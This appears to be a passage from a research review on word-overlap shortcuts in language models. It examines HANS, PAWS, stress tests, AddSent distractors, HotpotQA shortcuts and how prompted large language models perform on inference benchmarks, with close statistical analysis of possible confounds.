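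Other training settings seem to matter too. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model of the same size on MNLI and averaged 29.3% on all HANS counterexamples over three runs. The average in the 100 runs was about 15%, and a run that matched the best result for every rule would have reached only 31%. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Swapping words in real sentences

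A model might fail on HANS because sentences such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" are unlike most real text. McCoy, Min and Linzen found similar errors in MNLI itself. All 100 BERT runs got the same 526 of its 9,815 development pairs wrong. In one of these pairs, the premise describes a character leaving one animal behind and borrowing another, and the hypothesis reuses most of the words but swaps the animals' names.

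Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a large test for a related task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They started with questions from Quora and sentences from Wikipedia. A program labelled the words in each sentence by type, such as adjective or place name, and swapped words of the same type, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" The program kept a new sentence only if a language model scored it as nearly as probable as the original.

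Swapping words usually changes the meaning. To get enough pairs with the same meaning, Zhang and colleagues also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often reorders the words without changing the meaning. Five people judged each pair, and the main dataset includes only pairs on which at least four agreed. One pair removed by this rule was a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries exchanged, because only three of the five judges thought the meaning had changed.

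BERT fine-tuned on an existing set of Quora question pairs scored 90.5% on that set's own test questions and 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. About 31% of the PAWS pairs from Quora have the same meaning, so always answering "same" would score about 31%. If BERT labeled all of the same-meaning pairs correctly, it labeled around 97% of the others "same" by mistake. The original Quora data did little to train BERT against this error, because about 80% of its roughly 1,000 pairs with identical words have the same meaning.

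Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on PAWS to 85.0%, but a model that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words rose from 29.0% to 30.0%. A high score on PAWS therefore requires information beyond which words occur.

PAWS is a better test than HANS of whether the problem extends to realistic text, because its sentences are varied and people checked each label. HANS groups its items by sentence structure, which makes it better for finding out which rule a model follows. PAWS also has no equivalent of a shortened hypothesis that follows from a longer premise, because the task in PAWS is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

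### Lowering the overlap without changing the answer

HANS and PAWS keep overlap high and vary the meaning, whereas Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, kept the meaning and varied the overlap. They first examined a sample of errors by one of the best MNLI models of the time and attributed 29% of them to word overlap. In some of these, the model wrongly predicted entailment for pairs with high overlap. In others, it called entailed pairs neutral because they shared very few words.

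To test this on a larger scale, they added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MNLI development set. For the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", the hypothesis became "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true." The added words are always true, so the correct label stays the same, but the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise falls from three in six to three in ten.

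All six models that Naik and colleagues tested did worse on the changed pairs. Their scores fell by 10 to 27 percentage points on the half of the development data drawn from the same kinds of text as the training set. Most of the new errors were of the expected kind. For example, a simple network called BiLSTM wrongly answered "neutral" on about 11% of the original pairs and about 36% of the changed ones. People had little trouble with the addition, agreeing with the official labels 91% of the time.

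Lower overlap may not be the only cause, because "and true is true" is also an odd phrase. Another test by Naik and colleagues suggests that this oddness matters. They added the same phrase five times to the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged, which cannot reduce the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. Accuracy still fell, from 70.2% to 49.7% for BiLSTM, and false neutrals again made up a larger share of the errors. Naik and colleagues treat both tests as evidence about word overlap, but part of the effect probably comes from the strange, repetitive text.

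A good score on this kind of test means little if the model has seen the same addition during training. Naik and colleagues retrained a BiLSTM on pairs containing the phrase "and false is not true", and it then scored 68.9% on test pairs with that phrase. When they changed the phrase to "green is not red", it scored only 49.0%, because it had learned to ignore one particular phrase.

### Testing every level of overlap

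Rajaee and colleagues used the natural variation in word overlap in SNLI rather than changing examples artificially. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, combined all of SNLI into one test set, and measured accuracy at seven levels of overlap. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Share of the hypothesis's words found in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
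|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

At full overlap, the heuristic gap is 86 points for BERT and 82 for RoBERTa, similar to the results on HANS. People wrote the captions and sentences in these pairs, so the odd style of the HANS templates cannot fully explain the models' failures on HANS. Just below full overlap, the gap shrinks to 10 points for BERT and 3 for RoBERTa.

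On average, then, the bias towards entailment appears only at full overlap, but pairs with the same overlap can differ in difficulty. One test by Naik and colleagues consists of contradictions made by replacing one word with its opposite, such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story." Four of the five words match. On the part drawn from the same kinds of text as the training set, the six models scored between 6% and 36%, and on average 86% of their errors were false entailments. Those models were older and weaker than BERT, and the automatic substitutions sometimes failed to produce a contradiction. Even so, the result suggests that a new word helps a model only if the model can detect how it changes the meaning.

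### Reverse overlap bias

The imbalance reverses towards the bottom of the table. When fewer than a fifth of the words match, BERT gets 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. Rajaee and colleagues call this tendency to reject entailment when the texts share few words *reverse word-overlap bias*, or *reverse overlap bias* for short. The shortcut here is to label pairs "non-entailment", so the counterexamples are entailed pairs, such as the premise "A couple sits in the grass" with the hypothesis "People are outside."

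Random guessing among the three labels would produce some of this imbalance, since two of them count as non-entailment, but not all of it. Suppose BERT guessed at random on a share *g* of the pairs and answered the rest correctly. Its accuracy on entailed pairs would be 1 − 2*g*/3, so an accuracy of 55.5% implies that *g* is about 0.67. Its accuracy on non-entailed pairs would then be 1 − *g*/3, or about 78%. It was actually 96.7%, so BERT must have favoured non-entailment more than random guessing would.

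A difference in difficulty is harder to rule out. Accepting "People are outside" requires knowing that a couple are people and that grass is usually outdoors. A non-entailed pair with little overlap often describes two unrelated scenes, such as a woman tending a garden and a lady cooking dinner, and is easy to reject. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* found that, among SNLI pairs with no shared words, entailed pairs were the hardest of their class for BERT and contradictions were the easiest of theirs. Either a word-overlap shortcut or a difference in difficulty could explain that result. *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (2019) reports that errors on MNLI were most common at overlaps below 0.4 for both neutral and entailed pairs, which suggests that pairs with few shared words are often difficult whatever the right answer is.

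The test with "and true is true" lowers overlap without requiring any new knowledge, and it also made models reject entailed pairs. This result makes a real bias likely, even though the phrase is strange. The size of the bias is uncertain because the 41-point difference in BERT's accuracy also includes the effect of whatever makes the entailed pairs harder.

The two biases matter when people use inference models to check whether a summary is faithful to its source. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) compares entailment scores with the number of two-word sequences that a summary shares with its document. Many pairs with little overlap scored low, and many with high overlap scored high. This pattern is partly justified, since a copied sentence is usually faithful. But a model with both biases could reject an accurate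 summary that uses different words and accept one that copies a sentence but omits "not".

HANS also doesn't test for reverse overlap bias, because every hypothesis in it has full overlap with its premise. Such pairs make up less than 1% of MNLI. A model that passes HANS could still label correct paraphrases as non-entailment because they use different words. A change in training that only made a model answer "non-entailment" more often would improve its score on the HANS counterexamples and could worsen the reverse bias. Rajaee and colleagues found that three debiasing methods that helped on HANS did little for entailed pairs with low overlap. A fuller test reports accuracy separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs at each level of overlap.

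### Wrong labels at full overlap

BERT's 13.3% accuracy on non-entailed SNLI pairs with full overlap may be too low because some of the labels are wrong. Rajaee and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI has noisy examples, especially in rare groups such as this one. If a crowdworker entered an entailed sentence as a neutral one, a model that correctly answers "entailment" is marked wrong.

Non-entailed pairs with high word overlap are very rare in SNLI. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) found that only 8.5% of the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the highest overlap were contradictions. The percentages Gururangan and colleagues reported imply that SNLI has about 16,700 entailed pairs with full overlap but only about 760 non-entailed ones. If 2% of the truly entailed pairs were mislabeled, those errors would make up over 40% of the non-entailed group.

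The effect on BERT's score is easy to estimate. BERT accepts nearly every entailed pair at full overlap, so it would get nearly all the mislabelled pairs "wrong". If *n* is the share of the non-entailed labels that are mistaken, BERT's accuracy on the genuine counterexamples is approximately

$$\frac{13.3\%}{1-n}$$

If a quarter of the labels were wrong, the model's real accuracy would be about 18%, and if half were wrong, it would be about 27%. For its real accuracy to match the 83.0% on pairs just below full overlap, 84% of the labels would have to be wrong.

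That would take only about 640 mistakes, or less than 4% of the truly entailed pairs with full overlap. Bowman and colleagues had other workers check a tenth of SNLI, and the writer's label differed from the majority's in 6.8% of cases. The error rate is probably lower for hypotheses that just shorten the premise, since these are clear cases, but the overall rate does not rule out a large effect.

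HANS is a better check because its labels follow from the templates, and the linguists agreed with 97% of them. The same BERT models scored 13.3% on the SNLI pairs and 29.3% on the HANS counterexamples, while RoBERTa scored 17.6% and 48.2%. So the bias at full overlap is real, but wrong labels may well exaggerate it in SNLI. If the genuine SNLI counterexamples were as hard as those in HANS, about 55% of these SNLI pairs would have to be mislabeled to explain BERT's lower score on them, and about 63% to explain RoBERTa's.

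Researchers could settle the question with the 56,951 SNLI pairs that each have labels from five people. These should include roughly 75 non-entailed pairs with full word overlap, enough to distinguish 13% accuracy from 83%.

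## Testing a question-answering model with misleading sentences

Weissenborn and colleagues built a simple question-answering model around the shortcut. It looks for a phrase of the right type with many of the question's words nearby. The model gave exactly the right answer to 43.8% of the questions in SQuAD's development set and 25.8% of those in NewsQA, whose questions are about much longer CNN news stories.

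To find out whether a model relies on the shortcut, researchers need passages in which the shortcut leads to the wrong phrase.

### Writing a distractor sentence

Jia and Liang made such passages by adding one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph. This *distractor sentence* shares words with the question but doesn't answer it. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

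1. A program changes the content of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the true one, from a list with one entry for each of 26 types. The true answer here is a proper noun, and the entry for that type is "Central Park".
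3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer.

The finished sentence contains four of the question's seven words. It doesn't affect the true answer, because a fact about NBC's foreign distribution doesn't change which ABC division handles domestic distribution. The first step has to change a word for this to work, so if the program finds no word to change, it leaves the passage as it was. Jia and Liang read 100 distractors that had misled one of their models and found only one that could pass as an answer to the question, where the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly changes the meaning.

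Jia and Liang call the weakness they tested for *overstability*. Image classifiers often have the opposite weakness and can label a picture differently after a change too small for a person to see. Replacing one or two words in a text can completely change its meaning, but an overstable model responds as if nothing had changed. BERT makes similar errors on the subject-object swaps in HANS.

### How far the scores fell

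Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models, all older than BERT, on 1,000 SQuAD questions, using two versions of the test. AddOneSent adds a sentence chosen at random from those the crowdworkers approved. AddSent tries every approved sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| | Original passage | One random distractor | Worst distractor |
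|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| Mnemonic Reader (single model) | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

ReasoNet scored highest on the original passages, but Mnemonic Reader scored highest when the distractors were added. Jia and Liang suggest that this is because Mnemonic Reader has a component that connects distant parts of a paragraph, which may help it find all the evidence for the true answer.

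The column with random distractors gives the fairer comparison with people. With one random distractor, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost an average of 28.8. The worst-distractor score counts only the worst answer from up to five groups of three people, each of which answered a version of the question. With that many attempts, one group is likely to make a mistake even if the distractor misleads nobody. When people missed a question they had previously got right, they chose a phrase from the distractor in only 27.3% of cases.

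### Shared words, answer type and position

Jia and Liang examined four of the models more closely: single and combined versions of Match-LSTM and of BiDAF, a 2016 network that compares every word of the question with every word of the passage. When one of these models switched from an exactly right answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the distractor 96.6% of the time. The distractor clearly misled the models, but shared words are not the only possible reason, because the distractor also contains a phrase of the type the question asks for and always comes at the end of the passage.

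The combined BiDAF model's results suggest that it was harder to mislead when the distractor shared few words with the question or the original paragraph shared many. The comparison covers only questions that the model had answered exactly right on the original paragraph. Of those it still got right with the distractor added, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. The program always changes at least one word of the question, so the distractor for a short question may have little in common with it, while the distractor for a long question still shares many words with it. A sequence of four words from the question appeared in the original paragraph for 41.5% of the questions the model still got right, but for only 21.0% of those it got wrong.

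In one case, the question was "How does Kenya curb corruption?" and the added sentence said that Tanzania was curbing corruption. The added sentence offered no sensible answer, but the model answered "corruption".

A second method, AddAny, gives further evidence that shared words matter. It adds ten words that need not form a sentence. A program starts with random common words and replaces them one at a time with other common words or words from the question, aiming to make the model's answer as bad as possible. The average F1 of the four models fell to 6.7%, compared with 46.1% when the program could use only common words. Access to all the question's words therefore lowered the average by about 39 more points. But common words alone had already lowered it by nearly 30, so a model can be misled by words that draw little on the question's wording. Many of these sequences exploited quirks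 of one model. The words chosen to mislead the single Match-LSTM reduced its score to 7.6%, but the single BiDAF model still scored 57.1% on the same passages.

BiDAF can be misled by sentences that share fewer words with the question than the sentence containing the answer does. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) counted how many of the question's words each sentence contained, ignoring function words and word endings. In 65.7% of the AddSent questions tested, the sentence with the highest count contained the true answer. On these questions, BiDAF scored 58.2% when given the whole passage and 81.1% when given only that sentence. The distractors may mislead it partly because they follow the question's word order, which this count ignores.

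The type of the false answer probably matters as well. When Sugawara and colleagues gave BiDAF only the first two words of each SQuAD question, it reached an F1 of at least 50% on 22.4% of the questions. Two words such as "When did" reveal little beyond the type of answer. That can be enough to find the answer if the passage has only one date, but a distractor with a second date would make the answer ambiguous for a model that relies only on answer type. The team judged that ten of 60 sampled SQuAD questions had only one possible answer in the passage, compared with three of 60 in AddSent.

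Position can have a large effect even when the added sentence is unrelated to the question. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the evidence is often in the first sentence of a paragraph. They added an unrelated sentence from a collection of academic writing to each paragraph. Exact match for a transformer trained only to predict answers fell from 72% to about 62%, a relative drop of 13.4%. The same change lowered the score by only 3% on a small part of HotpotQA, which had less of this position bias.

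AddSent therefore shows that a model can't reliably tell an answer from a sentence that resembles one, but its score doesn't measure word overlap alone. To isolate overlap, a researcher could vary only the shared words, keeping the position and the false answer fixed. For the ABC question, the control might be "Central Park hosts a concert every summer." If the NBC sentence misled the model much more often than the control, the shared words would be the likely reason. Varying the position would also help, since a model that Jia and Liang retrained on distractors seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence.

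### Sorting ordinary questions by overlap

Researchers can also leave the passages unchanged and compare questions that share many words with their passage to questions that share few. Shinoda and colleagues did this with two sizes of BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD. They divided the questions using their cut-off of 0.3 for the share of a question's words found in the passage. The table shows exact match in percent. The two sets come from other researchers' split because SQuAD's official test set is not public.

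| Model and question set | Overlap up to 0.3 | Overlap above 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, development | 72.3 | 80.7 | 8.4 |
| BERT-base, test | 70.9 | 73.2 | 2.3 |
| BERT-large, development | 78.7 | 87.1 | 8.3 |
| BERT-large, test | 77.9 | 79.3 | 1.4 |

Both models did better on questions with more overlap, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Judging from the overall scores, the low-overlap group contained only about 5% of the development questions (roughly 500) and 7% of the test questions (roughly 800). With groups this small, the differences on the test set could be due to chance, but the differences on the development set are too large for chance to explain.

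BERT also answered more than 70% of the low-overlap questions exactly right, so it doesn't need high overlap to find most answers. It may still need some overlap, since a question with three matching words out of ten counts as low-overlap even if one of the three is a rare name right next to the answer.

Sugawara and colleagues found that in 76.3% of SQuAD questions, the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6% on these questions and 66.4% on the rest. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with longer passages, the scores were 65.1% and 45.2%. On two multiple-choice datasets, MCTest and RACE, a different model did slightly worse when the answer was in the best-matching sentence. But that model was weak, scoring only 34.3% overall on MCTest, where guessing would give 25%.

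They also split each dataset into easy and hard questions. A question was hard if its answer was outside the best-matching sentence and the model scored zero when it was given only the first two words of the question. BiDAF scored 45.2% on the hard SQuAD questions, compared with 77.2% on all of them. This drop is partly due to how they chose the questions. If BiDAF can answer a question from its first two words, it can probably answer the full question too, so removing all such questions would lower the score whether or not the model relied on overlap. The difference between 80.6% and 66.4% doesn't have this problem.

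However, questions with little overlap may be harder for other reasons. Sugawara and colleagues read 30 easy and 30 hard SQuAD questions without knowing which group each came from. After setting aside ambiguous questions and those with only one possible answer, they judged that matching words was enough to answer 13 of 22 easy questions but only 5 of 23 hard ones. Eleven of the hard questions required outside knowledge, compared with five of the easy ones. Four of the original 30 hard questions were ambiguous, compared with one of the 30 easy ones. A model that did not use word overlap could therefore still do worse on the hard group.

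Other work with BERT and similar models also suggests that missing knowledge is part of the problem. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, sorted SQuAD questions by what a reader needs to answer them. Commonsense knowledge was necessary for 22% to 25% of the questions the models got right and about half of those they got wrong. The team then added the missing facts to some questions and passages. Without retraining, the models did significantly better on questions they had missed. This supports the knowledge explanation, but the additions may also have helped by giving the question and passage more words in common.

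The iPod question from Shinoda and colleagues shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. A model must name another arena in which iPods have found use, "aside from recreational use". According to the passage, the iPod has become accepted as a business device, besides being an entertainment device. BERT answered "entertainment", the use the question excludes. To answer correctly, a model has to connect "aside from" with "besides" and "recreational" with "entertainment". BERT may not have learned these words well enough, or it may have learned them and still relied on other cues.

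### Questions that should take two steps

To prevent simple matching, some datasets use questions that require facts from two documents. HotpotQA has about 113,000 such questions. Each comes with two documents that contain the necessary facts and eight others that a program selected for their similarity to the question.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that a model can often find the answer by matching the question to a single sentence. One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked. The model is meant to find his employer, Tata Consultancy Services, in one document and the company's headquarters, Mumbai, in another. But none of the eight other documents mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" without using any information about Warrier. Jiang and Bansal read 50 questions that link documents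 in this way and found such a shortcut in 26.

To test whether models used this shortcut, they made altered copies of the document containing the answer. In this example, "Delhi" replaces "Mumbai" and "Valencia Street Circuit" replaces the company's name. The copy still has nearly all the words that led to the answer, but it describes a company with no connection to Warrier. For each answer document, they added four such copies at random positions in place of irrelevant documents, keeping the total at ten. They checked 50 altered examples and found none that conflicted with the true answer.

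Exact match for a strong model of the time fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. In 96.3% of the cases where the model changed from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer included text from an altered copy. The copies were in random places, so position is unlikely to explain this. The test is also more specific than AddSent, because the true document and its copies have almost the same wording and differ mainly in whether they connect to the rest of the question.

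But matching words can't account for all of the model's correct answers. If the model had chosen at random among the true document and four equally good matches, it would have kept about a fifth of its correct answers to linked questions. Jiang and Bansal left comparison questions unchanged, such as whether two people are the same age, but these make up only 21% of the set. Even if the model had got every comparison right, choosing at random on the rest would have given it an overall score of about 25%. Its actual score was slightly higher, so it must sometimes have had a better way to choose. Some questions can be answered in full from one document. For example, one asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single document says that *The Babadook* was her debut and names its producers.

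Ho and colleagues developed an automatic way to find questions with this shortcut. They take the five words on each side of the answer and remove function words, which leaves a set *S*. The words in *S* that also occur in the question form a second set, *O*. A question has the shortcut if

$$|O| \geq 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|O|}{|S|} \geq 0.65$$

Suppose six content words surround the answer. The question counts if four of them occur in it, a ratio of 0.67, but not if only three do. The team chose these thresholds after labelling 40 examples by hand.

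By this measure, 151 of 715 linked questions (21%) in a small part of HotpotQA have the shortcut. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions come from templates, 56 of 5,791 (1%) do. The HotpotQA figure is well below the 52% that Jiang and Bansal found by reading a small sample. The difference is too large to be due to the sample size, but the two counts measure different things. A single distinctive word, like "headquarters", can be enough to locate an answer, but the automatic rule requires at least two matching words close by and can miss a matching word that is more than five words away. Both counts describe only the questions, so finding out whether a model uses the shortcut requires a test like the one with altered documents.

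### Distractors and newer models

Recent tests give language models longer and more natural distractors. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added material to questions from eleven datasets and tested models from 2025. Some questions came with a random document, and others with a distractor that a language model had written based on the question. The team removed distractors that would have helped answer the question. The table shows scores in percent on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer.

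| Model | No added text | Random document | Distractor based on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

The random document serves as a control for the effect of extra text. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost only 2.3 points with the random document but 49.9 with the distractor, so the distractor's content must have caused most of the drop. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by almost the same amount with either text. The results also depend on the dataset, as the distractor lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by less than two points on SealQA, another question-answering set.

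These results show that models with strong general performance can still be misled by misleading text, but they don't show that the newer models rely on word overlap. A distractor written from the question is likely to share the question's topic as well as its words, and it may contain a believable false answer. If it states that answer outright, the model receives two conflicting texts and could interpret both correctly but still choose the wrong answer. In AddSent, by contrast, the added sentence and the original passage can both be true.

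Lee and colleagues found that when distractors were present, accuracy fell as models used more words to reason. They interpret this as models building on the misleading material, but harder questions could also cause both longer reasoning and more errors.

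## Testing prompted large language models on inference

The models that failed HANS in 2019 had all been trained on MNLI. A prompted model's low HANS score is harder to interpret, because prompting adds other reasons for failure.

### What changes when a model is prompted

Fine-tuning teaches a model what the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction mean and how often each is correct. A prompted model has to infer this from its input, which typically contains the premise, the hypothesis and a request to choose one of the three labels. It may misinterpret the request or favour one label regardless of the premise and hypothesis.

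McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found that the prompt strongly affected the scores of three models: Meta's LLaMA-65B, Google's PaLM-540B and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With instructions but no solved examples (*zero-shot* prompting), the models scored between 56.6% and 64.5% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. *Few-shot* prompting adds solved examples. With four of them, each with a short explanation, PaLM rose from 61.5% to 80.2% and GPT-3.5 from 64.5% to 74.6%. GPT-3.5 also did much better when the prompt joined the sentences as "If [premise], then [hypothesis]" than as "It is not the case that [hypothesis], let alone that [premise]", where it did no better than guessing.

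Researchers can also prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They call this *chain-of-thought* or step-by-step prompting and combine it with either of the other two styles.

### The Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight models, mostly from 2023, with all four combinations of these styles. Their test collection, the Shortcut Suite, includes 3,000 HANS pairs for each of the three overlap rules, spread evenly across labels and templates. It also includes 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs for comparison, spread evenly across labels.

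The table shows zero-shot accuracy on HANS in percent. The last two columns use the averages over the three rules. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Entailed pairs | Counterexamples: lexical overlap | Counterexamples: subsequence | Counterexamples: constituent | Average accuracy | Heuristic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 90 | 12 |
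| Gemini-Pro | 82.6 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 74 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 68 | −28 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.2 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 63 | 4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 98.2 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 57 | 82 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 68.8 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 56 | 26 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 70.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 54 | 33 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 79.1 | 41.7 | 25.5 | 14.6 | 53 | 52 |

GPT-4 did far better on the counterexamples than fine-tuned BERT, which got an average of 12% right. GPT-4 made no errors on the lexical overlap counterexamples, such as the premise "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The actor encouraged the lawyer." All of its errors on counterexamples were on pairs whose hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise.

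GPT-4's errors could mean that text copied from the premise misleads it in general, or that it misreads a few kinds of sentence. Each rule has only five templates for counterexamples, so a model that failed one completely and passed the rest would score 80%, the same as GPT-4's constituent score. Accuracy for each template would show which explanation is right.

LLaMA2-13B looks most like the fine-tuned models of 2019, with a gap of 82 points. Gemini-Pro's 47.2% on constituent counterexamples is also worse than it seems. Yuan and colleagues compare it with 50% for random guessing, but the prompt they show for a HANS pair offers three labels, two of which count as correct on these examples, so random guessing would score about 67%.

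The models also had trouble with PAWS, the set of sentence pairs with swapped words. Zero-shot GPT-4 scored 73.7% on ordinary pairs of Quora questions and 64.2% on PAWS, while Gemini-Pro fell from 75.9% to 47.4%. The models labeled more of the PAWS pairs as duplicates, which is consistent with relying on shared words.

Another part of the suite adds a phrase such as "red is red", repeated five times, to the start or end of the premise or hypothesis in MNLI pairs. As in the tests by Naik and colleagues, only additions to the hypothesis lower the overlap. Average accuracy with step-by-step prompting was about 63% on the original pairs, 56% with additions to the premise and 53% with additions to the hypothesis. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from the odd text. The three-point difference between premise and hypothesis additions could reflect reverse overlap bias, but it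 may be partly due to chance because each position used a different quarter of the pairs.

### A fixed preference for "entailment"

HANS can't distinguish a model that says "entailment" because the words match from one that says it about almost any pair. Suppose a model answers "entailment" for a share *a* of the entailed pairs and a share *b* of the counterexamples. Its accuracy on the counterexamples is 1 − *b*, so

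$$\text{heuristic gap} = a - (1-b) = a + b - 1 = 2p - 1$$

where *p* = (*a* + *b*)/2 is the share of all HANS pairs that it calls entailed, since half of them have each label. The gap is thus just another way of stating how often the model answers "entailment". A model that gives this answer 90% of the time has a gap of 80 points whether or not overlap has anything to do with it.

For a model fine-tuned on MNLI, the MNLI test score largely rules out a fixed preference for one label. BERT, for example, couldn't have reached 84% with such a preference. Many prompted models score much lower on MNLI, so a label preference is a serious alternative explanation for their results. On the balanced MNLI pairs, Yuan and colleagues found that zero-shot LLaMA2-13B and ChatGLM3 favoured "entailment", while GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B favoured "neutral".

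Mistral-7B's preference for answering "not entailed" raised its score on the lexical overlap counterexamples. It got 96.2% of them right, nearly as many as Gemini-Pro, but it correctly labeled only 53.9% of the entailed pairs for the same rule. Its average of 75% is still better than guessing, so it did use some of the sentences' structure, but much less than the 96.2% suggests.

Comparing HANS with MNLI helps to separate the two explanations. One third of the MNLI pairs in the suite are entailed, so a model can earn at most 33.3 points of accuracy from them. The rest must come from non-entailed pairs. If *A* is the model's accuracy, then the share of non-entailed pairs that it labels correctly is at least

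$$\frac{A - 1/3}{2/3}$$

With few-shot prompts, LLaMA2-70B scored 57.8% on MNLI, so it correctly labelled at least 37% of the non-entailed pairs. It recognised only 2.8% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. The model could clearly give answers other than "entailment", and shared words are the obvious candidate explanation for why it rarely did so on HANS. ChatGLM3, also with few-shot prompts, got every non-entailed HANS pair wrong. But it scored only 35.6% on MNLI, barely more than it would get by always answering "entailment", so its failure on HANS is little evidence that it relied on overlap.

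MNLI pairs differ from HANS pairs in style and vocabulary as well as overlap. A closer control would keep the HANS vocabulary but change the hypothesis to share few words with the premise. Given "The doctor near the actor danced", a model biased toward accepting hypotheses would also accept "A lawyer slept", while a model that relied on overlap would reject it.

### Do larger models rely on overlap more?

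Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts with zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Their few-shot results for LLaMA2 fit this well. As the model grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the lexical overlap counterexamples fell from 75.3% to 48.5% to 3.6%. Accuracy on the counterexamples for the other two rules also fell with each increase in size.

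The zero-shot scores don't rise steadily with model size. The three LLaMA2 models scored 40.0%, 42.2% and 40.7% on lexical overlap counterexamples, while the 70B model did better than both smaller ones on the other two kinds. In the later LLaMA3 series, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model on constituent counterexamples (11.1% against 40.1%) but better on lexical overlap (96.8% against 89.2%).

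Comparisons between model families contradict the claim. GPT-4, presumably one of the largest models tested, did best on HANS by a wide margin, and ChatGLM3, the smallest model of known size, got every counterexample wrong when given few-shot prompts. Differences in training could outweigh size, but they also mean that a trend within LLaMA2 may not hold for other models.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024) repeat the claim about size in their survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. They suggest that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt and so pick up more of the misleading patterns in them. This could explain why size hurt LLaMA2 only when the prompt contained examples.

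### Examples and step-by-step reasoning

Yuan and colleagues chose three MNLI pairs at random for the few-shot prompts. They then repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with examples from the same HANS set as the test pairs. The table shows the percent accuracy for these and several other prompts, averaged over the three rules.

| Model | Prompt | Entailed pairs | Counterexamples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
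| GPT-3.5-Turbo | No examples | 65.2 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | MNLI examples | 93.8 | 23.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | HANS examples | 83.4 | 60.5 | 72.0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | No examples | 98.2 | 16.3 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA2-13B | No examples, step by step | 55.4 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MNLI examples | 99.8 | 2.8 | 51.3 |
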